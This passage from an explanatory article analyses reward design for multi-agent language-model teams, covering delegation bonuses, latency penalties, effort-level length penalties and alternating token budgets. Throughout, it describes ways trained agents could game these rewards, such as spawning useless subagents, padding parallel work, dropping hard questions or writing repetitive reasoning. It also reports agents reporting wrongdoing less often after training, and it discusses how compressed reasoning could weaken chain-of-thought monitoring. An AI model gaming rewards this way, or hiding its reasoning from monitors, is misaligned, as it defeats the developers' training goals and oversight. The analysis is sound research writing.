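Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded telling anyone outside the team. Their experiments did not include a single-agent training run for comparison, so the decline could come from the shared reward, the deadline, or long training on any task score. They also cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or gave them other ways to respond.

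The shared reward also did not make the agents more cooperative in general. In a public goods game, where each player can keep its money or pay into a pot that benefits everyone, average contributions rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended near 50%, about the same as at step 50. From step 150 on, in 71% of runs, nobody contributed in the final round. When players could punish those who withheld money, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

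## Rewards for delegating and finishing sooner: Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1 with a deadline and a penalty for hiring too few agents, but no reward for delegating well or finishing early. Two Chinese companies included those aims in their rewards in 2026. Moonshot AI rewards the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 for creating subagents and for subagents that finish their work. DeepSeek rewards a team for collaborating and penalises it for taking longer. However, delegating is useful only if it leads to a better or faster result, and a model can learn to delegate without getting either.

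### Kimi's three terms

The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) can search, browse and run code itself. It also has a tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and another that gives a subagent a task and later returns one message with the result. Several subagents can work at once, but the orchestrator doesn't have to use any. The reward for a solution *y* to a task *x* is

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y)$$

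where PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the task.

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, is a bonus for creating subagents. It addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself although it could delegate. An orchestrator that has never delegated is likely to write vague instructions and misread the replies, so its early attempts score worse than working alone. Training then makes delegation rarer, until no rollout in a group delegates and there are none to compare with working alone.

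A bonus for creating subagents can cause the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards the share of subagents that complete their subtasks.

Moonshot labels $r_{\text{parallel}}$ an "instantiation reward", whereas Zhang describes it as a reward for real speed-up over a serial run. A useless subagent would count towards an instantiation reward even though it speeds nothing up.

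Moonshot describes both bonuses in words, so the scales in the next example are invented. In it, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of subagents divided by 20, $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subagents that finish, and both weights start at 0.2.

| Rollout | $r_{\text{perf}}$ | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | Reward, weights 0.2 | Reward, weights 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
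| 5 subagents, all finish, right answer | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20 subagents, 2 finish, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 20 subagents with trivial tasks, all finish, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

The bonuses give the team of five a higher reward than the single agent, as intended, and the finish bonus limits the third rollout's reward. It doesn't limit the fourth's, because a subagent can easily finish a trivial task. If every rollout failed the task, the fourth would earn the highest reward in its group.

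### Why the bonuses fade to zero

Moonshot reduces both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only the task result counts. Kimi's launch announcement describes this as encouraging parallelism early and gradually shifting the focus to task success. The bonuses need to last until the orchestrator delegates well enough to raise the task score. After that, the task score can sustain delegation without the bonuses, and keeping them would only continue to reward rollouts like the fourth.

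Whether this works gradually depends on how training turns rewards into advantages. When every rollout in a group fails, only the bonuses make their rewards differ. Dividing by the spread of those rewards would then cancel the bonuses' common weight, so a weight of 0.001 would push as hard toward useless subagents as a weight of 0.2, until the weight reached exactly zero. The same happens with a length penalty when every answer is correct. The training objective in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so the push shrinks along with the weights.

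Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training. The chart doesn't mark when the bonuses ended, and their schedule isn't public, so this isn't good evidence that delegation became worthwhile without them. Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail or comparisons for anyone to reproduce the method.

Moonshot also encouraged delegation by building training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but these tasks might have led it to delegate some of the work even without any bonus.

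### Training only the orchestrator

The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and training never changes them. Training treats their replies like search results that the orchestrator reads and reacts to.

Moonshot says that freezing the subagents avoids having to divide credit for a result among them and makes training more stable, since the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to subagents that keep changing. To save compute, Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and moved to larger ones later.

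*E³-Orch* also trains only the orchestrator. Its reward covers results, costs and completeness, which means that the orchestrator's plans are well formed and can be carried out. The completeness term can penalize some bad delegation based on the plan alone, whereas Kimi's finish bonus reflects it only after the subagents fail.

Freezing the subagents prevents them from getting better at searching or at reporting what they found. It also leaves some noise in the orchestrator's reward, because a good plan can still fail if a subagent happens to perform badly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, add a third problem. If a developer later uses the newly trained model in both roles, the orchestrator has to work with subagents that differ from the ones it trained with.

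### Critical steps

Moonshot limits how long a rollout can run, in training and in testing, but not by counting every step. It counts critical steps, the steps on the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. A rollout is a series of stages. In each stage *t*, the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents, and the stage lasts until the slowest subagent is done:

$$C = \sum_t \left( m_t + \max_i s_{t,i} \right)$$

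Here *C* is the number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t* (usually one), and $s_{t,i}$ is the number subagent *i* takes.

Suppose a rollout has three stages with one orchestrator step each, and the subagents do 30 steps of work in the second stage.

| How the second stage is organised | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three subagents, 10 steps each | 3 + 10 = 13 | 33 |
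| Three subagents, with 2, 2 and 26 steps | 3 + 26 = 29 | 33 |
| Three subagents with 10 steps each, plus twenty with 1 step each | 3 + 10 = 13 | 53 |

An orchestrator that did the 30 steps itself would need 32 in total, since it would skip the step for delegating. The lopsided split therefore saves almost nothing, although it uses as many subagents as the even one. The twenty extra subagents in the last row add 20 steps of computation without raising the count. They don't lower it either, so the orchestrator gains nothing by adding them.

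The number of critical steps is limited but does not enter the reward. Like Avalon-M1's deadline, the limit favours a team that divides its work well. A rollout that solves the task in 13 critical steps gets no more reward than one that takes 29, as long as both are within the limit.

Some designs reward the proportion of work done in parallel, which makes padding profitable. *Parason* (2026), which trains a single model to reason along several branches at once, includes a bonus based on

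$$\eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{latency}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

where $L_{\text{latency}}$ is the number of tokens on the longest path and $L_{\text{total}}$ the number on all branches. If every step in the table were one token, the even split would score 0.61 and the padded version 0.75. *Parason* caps this bonus and also penalises the length of the longest path itself. In a team the danger would be greater, because the padding would consist of whole agents with their own tool calls.

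### What Kimi's swarm gained

With its subagents, which Moonshot calls an agent swarm, K2.5 beat the same model working alone on all three benchmarks that *Kimi K2.5* compares.

| Benchmark (score in %) | One agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard searches) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (filling tables, item F1) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp is much smaller, at 3.5 points, when the single agent can discard its history each time its context fills up. K2.5 scored 74.9% alone in that setup. Much of the swarm's advantage on this test seems to come from having more steps and context. Its orchestrator had only 15 steps, but each subagent had up to 100 and a separate context. Moonshot's own benchmark consists of tasks chosen to suit parallel work, such as reading more than 100 documents.

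On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest saving at the highest target score. Kimi's announcement gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps and bases the time saving on it. The two reductions are equal only if all steps take about the same time, but running a program can take far longer than a search.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found that K2.5 delegates readily but doesn't always save time. Ten models orchestrated the same pool of subagents on eight kinds of task. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. K2.5 averaged 32.8% across the tasks, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4, the best of the ten.

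This is what one might expect from a model that once earned a bonus for creating subagents, but it is weak evidence of the bonus's effect, because the orchestrators in SwarmBench could not use tools themselves and worked with unfamiliar subagents. Qwen3.5-397B also ran an unusually large number of subagents in parallel. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page, Moonshot still trains the swarm with this method, and the swarm now uses a newer model, K3, and up to 300 subagents.

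### DeepSeek's penalty for time

Kimi's subagents report back and stop, so it is easy to divide a rollout into stages. Rollouts are harder to divide in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), where a lead agent creates teammates that stay available throughout. Each teammate starts either from scratch or with a copy of the lead's history. All the agents edit one copy of the code, message each other and keep a shared task list. A message can put an idle teammate back to work at any time.

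DeepSeek trained these teams with a reward that combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and sending messages, and a penalty for derived latency. DeepSeek gives neither the weights nor a schedule for reducing them.

To calculate derived latency, DeepSeek represents the rollout as a graph of events, with an arrow wherever one event had to wait for another. It assigns each event a duration, using fixed speeds for reading and writing tokens, regardless of server load, and measured times for tool calls. The latency is the total duration of the longest path through the graph.

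The next example assumes that agents write 100 tokens per second and ignores reading time.

| Event | Tokens written | Tool time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead plans and delegates | 2,000 | 0 s | 20 s |
| Teammate A codes and tests | 6,000 | 30 s | 90 s |
| Teammate B codes and tests | 12,000 | 10 s | 130 s |
| Lead merges and tests | 1,000 | 40 s | 50 s |

If the teammates work at the same time, the longest path runs through B and takes 20 + 130 + 50 = 200 seconds. If A can't start until B has finished, the path runs through both and takes 290 seconds, with the same tokens and tool calls. A penalty on total tokens would be the same for both rollouts, while a latency penalty would be smaller for the first.

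The penalty also partly discourages agents from exploiting the collaboration bonus, because a message that makes another agent wait can lengthen the longest path. But teammate A has 40 seconds to spare and could fill them with pointless messages without adding to the latency, provided that no agent on the longest path stops to read them. Like Kimi's critical steps, derived latency doesn't count the compute used by agents off that path.

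A shared latency penalty also raises the problem of credit again, since teammate A loses reward for a delay that B caused. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, scale the penalty for each agent call by

$$w(o) = \frac{\ell(o)}{T}$$

where $\ell(o)$ is the length of the longest path through call *o* and *T* is the latency of the whole run. In the example, the longest path through A takes 20 + 90 + 50 = 160 seconds, so the choice to use A gets 0.8 of the penalty and the choice to use B gets all of it.

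LAMaS trains a small network that decides which agents to call. On school mathematics problems, LAMaS took 11.7 seconds per question, compared with 48.1 for MaAS, an earlier system of the same type. Their accuracy was similar (93.7% for LAMaS and 93.4% for MaAS). Some of the time saved comes from a separate controller that can end a run early, for instance when the agents agree, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

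### How DeepSeek's teams performed

DeepSeek tested its teams on two programming benchmarks with time limits. The first was 172 tasks from ProgramBench, with up to three attempts at each, scored as the share of attempts that earned at least 0.95 out of 1. The second was the part of FrontierSWE v2 that doesn't need GPUs, scored as an average over five attempts.

| Benchmark | Time limit | One agent | Team |
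|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench subset | 1 hour | 12.79% | 13.59% |
| ProgramBench subset | 8 hours | 20.39% | 30.04% |
| FrontierSWE v2 subset | 1 hour | 10.50% | 13.50% |
| FrontierSWE v2 subset | 20 hours | 28.20% | 32.90% |

The team was ahead at every time limit on both benchmarks. The ProgramBench difference is about four attempts out of 516 at one hour, which could easily be chance, and about 50 attempts at eight hours.

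These results are encouraging for teams, but they don't show that the reward produced them, because DeepSeek reports no results for teams trained without the collaboration bonus or without the latency penalty. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary and compares the strongest team configuration it observed with the strongest single agent available. A team can also write far more tokens than one agent in the same eight hours, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. With Avalon-M1, a different model in a different setup, teams gained almost nothing on ProgramBench.

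### Teams rewarded only for the answer

A team can also become faster without a reward for speed. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues trained teams to answer hard research questions and measured critical steps throughout, but did not include them in the reward. A rollout earns 1 if another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges that the final answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no bonus for delegating and no penalty for tokens, steps or time.

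LEAD-RL trains the orchestrator and up to 16 subagents together, with one model in every role. The orchestrator gets the ordinary group-relative advantage. For the subagents, DeepSeek V4 Pro labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Its input includes the question, the reference answer, and the subagent's instructions, report and collected evidence, but not whether the team succeeded. A helpful or harmful label becomes neutral if DeepSeek V4 Pro's stated confidence in it is below 0.8. The final label determines whether the subagent receives the team's advantage.

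| Report | Team did better than average | Team did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Positive advantage | Zero |
| Neutral | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
| Harmful | Zero | Negative advantage |

A subagent that found good evidence therefore doesn't receive the penalty when the orchestrator misuses that evidence. Each advantage is also divided by the number of subagents that receive one, so larger teams don't produce larger updates.

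The subagents learn partly from the judge's opinion, although Wu and colleagues describe the labels as a filter on the team's reward and not as an additional reward. Suppose a team's advantage is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, whatever a certain subagent reports. The subagent's advantage then averages zero for reports labelled neutral, +0.5 for those labelled helpful and −0.5 for those labelled harmful, even though none of the reports changed the team's result. Neither the labels nor the team reward depends on the number of steps, so any gain in speed is still a side effect.

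Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a 124-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp. All three reinforcement learning runs started from a version already trained on example rollouts.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Then the orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
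| Then both roles, shared advantage | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Then both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

LEAD-RL needed 24.5% fewer critical steps than training with a shared advantage and was 2.49 points more accurate. Better reports may have reduced repeated searches by the orchestrator, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. LEAD-RL improved accuracy over the starting version by only about one point, and the other two methods lowered it.

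The saving in steps is also much smaller when measured against the original model. Before any training, the model needed 251 critical steps per question and scored 58.0%. Training on examples raised accuracy to 72.5% but increased the critical steps to 403, and LEAD-RL then reduced them to 244. The final model is therefore far more accurate than the original at about the same speed.

The second row is the closest to an independent test of Kimi's decision to freeze the subagents. It had the lowest accuracy and the longest path, though it lacked Kimi's bonuses, limit on critical steps and specially built tasks. The result suggests that freezing the subagents isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show how well Moonshot's full method works.

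After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's critical steps began to climb faster, with no lasting gain in correct answers. The reward leaves out speed, so it did not discourage this increase. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a saved version by both accuracy and steps instead of taking the last one. LEAD-RL had more versions to choose from because it ran for 60 updates, while the other two methods ran for about 35.

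### Choosing the weights

A designer who rewards speed or delegation has to decide how much weight to give each relative to a correct answer, and when to change that weight. Zhang found no theory of how to schedule these changes and suggests making them when a measurement shows that the behaviour has settled, rather than after a set number of training steps. In practice, developers choose the values by hand and often keep them private.

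A few papers have published their weights. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of four small models, sets the weight of its token cost at 0.25 for both of its tasks, although the two tasks use models of different sizes. Wu and colleagues give a full schedule, but their weight controls how strongly subagents learn and is not applied to a term in the reward. It stays at 0.4 for the first tenth of training, falls to 0.2 by the 70% mark and remains there.

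*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds its scores for accuracy, format, diversity and efficiency without weighting them. The diversity score is the average of two yes-or-no scores, one of them for making enough calls in parallel, so parallel work can add at most half a point, compared with one point for a correct answer. Calls beyond that threshold earn nothing more, which is an advantage over a bonus for each subagent.

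LAMaS is an exception to setting every weight by hand. Shi and colleagues choose a minimum average accuracy, $a_{\min}$, and let training adjust the weight on accuracy, $\lambda$, to stay near it. After each batch with average accuracy $a$, the new weight is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + k\,\frac{a_{\min} - a}{a_{\min}}\right)$$

where $k$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the minimum is 90% and a batch scores 81%, the fraction equals 0.1 and accuracy becomes more important in the next batch. If the batch scores 99%, the fraction equals −0.1, and saving time becomes relatively more important. Shi and colleagues set the minimum to the accuracy that the same orchestrator reached when they trained it without a latency penalty.

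In LAMaS, both the minimum and the weights on time and money are still set by hand. The orchestrator could also save time by giving up on hard questions, as long as it did well enough on easy ones, because the minimum applies to the average. The starting weights and any schedules for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are not public, so anyone copying their rewards has to find the values by trial and error.

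## Length penalties: DeepSeek's effort levels and Kimi's alternating budget

A length penalty counts every token an agent writes, whereas DeepSeek's latency penalty ignores tokens written while a slower teammate is still working. Developers first used length penalties on single reasoning models, which can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, often repeating checks they have already made. It is hard to remove this repetition without also removing reasoning that hard problems need. DeepSeek trains one model to follow a requested level of effort, while Moonshot turns a token budget on and off during training. Both companies tested these methods on single agents.

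### Early length rewards

Moonshot's earlier model Kimi k1.5 (2025) learned from a comparison of lengths within each group of answers. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the length score of an answer with *n* tokens as

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest answer scores +0.5 and the longest −0.5, and a weighted version of this score joins the reward for correctness. Wrong answers can lose from it but never gain, so the model gets no bonus for failing quickly. The longest answer loses 0.5 whether it is ten times as long as the shortest or ten tokens longer, so the pressure continues however short the answers become.

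*L1*, published by Aggarwal and Welleck in the same year, puts a target length *b* in the prompt and penalises any difference from it:

$$r = c - \alpha\,|b - n|$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the target is 2,000 tokens and *α* is 0.0003, answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens both lose 0.3. Users can control the length this way, but they have to guess how many tokens a problem needs.

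*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang et al., 2025) instead adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem, penalizing extra tokens more heavily on problems the model usually solves than on those it usually fails.

### Length bias without a length term

A model can also learn to write longer or shorter answers even when the reward ignores length. The original form of GRPO averages the training loss over the tokens of each answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000. Each token is weighted by −0.001 in the short answer and by −0.0001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short correct answers more than long ones. A model that fails often may drift towards longer answers, and one that usually succeeds may drift towards shorter ones.

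*Kimi K2.5* divides by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, so tokens with equal advantages get equal weight in the update. This is closer to the exact gradient of the average reward, which sums the contributions of all tokens without dividing by answer length.

For a team, removing this bias conflicts with the aim of keeping large teams from dominating training. WideSeek-R1 averages over each agent's tokens for that purpose, so in a failed rollout, each token from a subagent that wrote 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight of a token from one that wrote 1,000.

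Scheduling can also bias training toward short attempts. DeepSeek starts each training step once enough attempts have finished, without waiting for the slowest. Short attempts finish first, so early batches contain too many of them. To correct this, DeepSeek limits how many attempts from each dataset run at once and can discard some of the short ones that return early. The problem is probably worse for teams, whose rollouts can last for hours.

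### DeepSeek's effort level

The instructions to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* include an effort level *b* between 1 and 100 and explain that higher values ask for more thorough reasoning. In training, the model attempts each task several times at each of a few levels. An answer with $\ell$ reasoning tokens receives this addition to its reward:

$$r_{\text{len}} = -\min\left(C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right), \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

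$L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient $k(b)$ starts at $k_0$ for the lowest effort level, $b_{\min}$, and falls to about 37% of its value each time the effort rises by $\tau$.

DeepSeek doesn't publish the values, so the settings in this example are invented. The coefficient is 0.4 at effort 25, $\tau$ is 25, the reference length is 10,000 tokens and the largest deduction is 1.

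| Effort | Coefficient | Deduction for 20,000 tokens | Length at which the deduction reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 25,000 tokens |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.29 | 68,000 tokens |
| 75 | 0.054 | 0.11 | 185,000 tokens |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 502,000 tokens |

The coefficient determines how much extra tokens must improve accuracy to be worth writing. At effort 25, another 10,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points, while at effort 100 the threshold is two points.

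DeepSeek compares an answer only with other answers to the same task at the same effort level. In the example, a 20,000-token answer loses 0.76 more reward at effort 25 than at effort 100, solely because of the instruction. If both levels shared a group, low-effort answers would tend to score below the group's average and high-effort answers above it, whatever the model wrote. These effects would cancel out over many rollouts, but they would add noise.

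Within one effort level, a longer correct answer still earns less than a shorter one. Suppose the model gives two correct answers, one with 10,000 tokens and one with 20,000. At effort 25 they earn 0.6 and 0.2, which gives advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. At effort 100 they earn 0.98 and 0.96, and the advantages are only +0.01 and −0.01. The model therefore learns to shorten its answers mostly when it is instructed to use little effort.

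Dividing by the spread of rewards would undo this, because it would turn both pairs of advantages into +1 and −1. DeepSeek describes only subtracting the mean, but its appendix lists "subgroup reward normalization" among the reasons why measured lengths may differ from its theory, so training may also include the division.

### Where the pressure stops

Once the length deduction reaches its cap, extra tokens don't increase it. At effort 25 in the example, answers of 30,000 and 90,000 tokens both lose 1. If every answer in a group is longer than 25,000 tokens, the deductions cancel and only correctness affects the advantages. WideSeek-R1's length term also levels off at a maximum.

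The cap helps on very hard problems, where even the shortest correct answer is long. But once the penalty reaches the cap, extra length no longer increases it. A smaller cap also keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers further apart. With a cap of 1, a correct answer of 25,000 tokens at effort 25 earns 0, and a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens earns −0.2. If the cap were 0.5, every correct answer would earn at least 0.5 and every wrong one at most 0, so a wrong answer could not close the gap by being short.

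DeepSeek chose an exponential coefficient so that equal steps in effort would add roughly equal numbers of tokens. Let $p(\ell)$ be the chance of having solved a problem after $\ell$ tokens. The best length is the point where one more token adds as much to that chance as it costs:

$$p'(\ell) = \frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}}$$

DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of another token shrinks exponentially, as $p'(\ell) \approx a\,e^{-\ell/s}$, where *a* is the benefit at the start and *s* is larger for problems on which long reasoning stays useful. Solving for the best length gives

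$$\ell^*(b) \approx s \log\frac{a L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

Only the last term depends on effort, and it grows linearly. If *s* is 5,000 tokens and $\tau$ is 25, each 25 points of effort add 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation that holds only below the cap.

### What more effort achieves

Raising the effort from 25 to 100 improved accuracy on every test in this table and required about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

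| Test (score in %) | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.4 | 90.6 |

More reasoning mainly helps on problems that the model can't solve with a little reasoning. On MathArena Apex 2025, a very hard mathematics benchmark, the model's score rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, which accounts for about 5 of the 9.2 points gained in the eight-benchmark average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose by only 1.3 points.

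The model also adjusts how much it writes to the problem at a given level of effort. At effort 100, it wrote an average of 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition, and 86,100 on MathArena Apex. A fixed target length like the one in *L1* can't adapt this way unless the user knows beforehand which problems are hard.

In measurements, effort levels between 60 and 80 use less than half the tokens of effort 100 and achieve most of the accuracy. Under the theory's straight line, effort 70 would use about three quarters of the tokens of effort 100 if the total growth were 2.5-fold. The final step to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for a marginal gain, so DeepSeek recommends the highest setting only for the hardest tasks. Its public service offers effort levels of 50, 75 and 100 under the names low, high and max.

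Accuracy is less predictable for coding agents. DeepSeek tested two coding benchmarks with three scaffolds, the software that prompts a model and gives it tools. Higher effort settings made runs longer in all six combinations, but in most of them accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. These tests also don't separate the effect of the length penalty from that of the instruction, which could change how the model reasons even if training had no length penalty.

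### Kimi's Toggle

Moonshot found that models trained on tight token budgets often cut their reasoning short on hard problems even when later given larger budgets. It calls this length overfitting. DeepSeek's method may reduce this by including high effort levels in training. To address it, *Kimi K2.5* uses Toggle, which switches between two rewards every *m* training steps.

In the free phase, an answer *y* to problem *x* earns its ordinary reward $r(x, y)$, up to the model's maximum length. In the budget phase, the reward is

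$$\tilde r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } \bar r(x) < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y| \le \text{budget}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\bar r(x)$ is the model's average accuracy on the problem and $\lambda$ is a threshold. The budget therefore applies only to problems that the model already solves reliably.

Each problem's budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to it at the start of training. Suppose those answers have 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the chosen percentile is the 50th, the budget is 8,000 tokens. The next table applies that budget to two problems with eight attempts each and uses an invented threshold of 75%.

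| Problem | Correct answers | Correct and within budget | Answers earning 1 in the budget phase | Answers earning 1 in the free phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

For the easy problem, the five short answers get an advantage of +0.375 in the budget phase and the three long ones get −0.625. In the free phase all eight answers earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. Easy problems therefore mostly train the model to be brief. On the hard problem the budget doesn't apply, so all four correct answers earn full reward in both phases, which trains the model to find the answer.

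A correct answer that exceeds the budget still gets the same reward as a wrong one, a flaw *DRPO* criticises in other length penalties. Toggle limits the harm by basing the budget on the model's own correct answers, so the model has already solved the problem within it. The budget also stays fixed, so answers don't have to keep getting shorter, as they do with the group comparison used for Kimi k1.5.

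Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model. Output fell by 25–30% on average with almost no loss of performance, and the model repeated checks and mechanical calculations much less often. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers to general science questions. Moonshot compared the model before and after Toggle, but not with a version trained on a constant budget, so the results are good evidence that Toggle shortens answers but don't show how much the free phase helps.

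K2.5 used fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of seven reasoning benchmarks and scored higher on all seven. On AIME 2025, it averaged 25,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The two models also differ in other ways, so these results can't be attributed to the alternating budget alone. Gemini 3 Pro used 15,000 tokens on AIME 2025 and scored about one point lower than K2.5.

### Does shorter reasoning stay readable?

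People and automated monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. A length penalty could make this harder by training the model to leave out the sentences that explain a decision, or to write in shorthand that readers can't understand.

Avalon-M1 had no length penalty, but its reasoning still became terser, perhaps because of the deadline. Zarov and colleagues found that agents across 62 environments used "a", "an" and "the" less often in their reasoning over training, though the decline was not steady. Avalon calculates time at 50 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning on the longest path use up 20 seconds of the team's time limit. The deadline therefore works as an indirect length penalty, but Zarov and colleagues did not test this explanation with a training run that had no deadline.

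Reinforcement learning can also change a model's language without any time pressure. A check on the final answer gives the same reward however the model words its reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that training on such checks allows the language to drift without limit, and finds that drift appears when the model learns reasoning tasks that its base version couldn't do. The paper studies unusual and seemingly nonsensical language, not missing articles, but its results make it less certain that Avalon's deadline alone caused the model to drop articles.

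OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. Its summary reports no finding about length pressure. Reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning reveals, while better pretraining helps them solve problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor. A length penalty could add to the problem if it rewards a model for leaving out reasoning it no longer needs to write down, but this is a conjecture.

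Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained three small single models on mathematics problems, using the length rewards of Kimi k1.5 and *L1*, as well as ThinkPrune, which cuts off answers at a fixed limit and puts no pressure on shorter ones. They tested each *L1* model at three target lengths, for fifteen settings in all.

They first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning helps another model predict what the original model will answer to a similar question. If the predictor is right with probability $a_0$ without the reasoning and $a_1$ with it, the score is

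$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A rise from 60% to 72%, for example, gives a score of 30%, because the reasoning removes 30% of the predictor's errors.

The score fell significantly in eleven of the fifteen settings, but not always where the reasoning was shortest.

| Model | Length reward | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | *L1* | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
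| Qwen3-4B | Kimi k1.5 | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Kimi k1.5 | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and of Olmo3-7B by 29% without reducing the score. Most of the drops in score that did occur happened because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, and no explanation could make those inconsistent answers predictable. In a diabetes task, the original Olmo model gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time. After training with *L1* at the middle of the three target lengths, that fell to 83.5%. The trained model's reasoning still named blood glucose as the main factor, even when the answer didn't follow from it.

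Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading hints to questions, such as a claim that most doctors would choose a certain wrong answer, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had changed the answer. In this test, the monitor mostly did as well with the shortened reasoning as with the original, and only very heavy compression caused losses. A model can admit a hint's influence in one sentence. The losses depended on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning, not on its absolute length.

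That makes Toggle's saving of 25–30% look fairly safe, while a very strong penalty is riskier. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but rewarding length doesn't reliably make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) compares a simple reward for length with a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The length reward was competitive only on a model whose reasoning had earlier been compressed. It brought no improvement on safety benchmarks, and in one test it led to long, repetitive reasoning written to collect the reward.

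### Whose tokens count in a team

A designer who applies a length penalty to a team of agents has to decide which tokens to count. Suppose an orchestrator writes 3,000 tokens and three subagents, working in parallel, write 4,000, 4,000 and 9,000. The orchestrator then writes 200 more tokens to create a fourth subagent, which runs in parallel with the others and writes 4,000 useless tokens.

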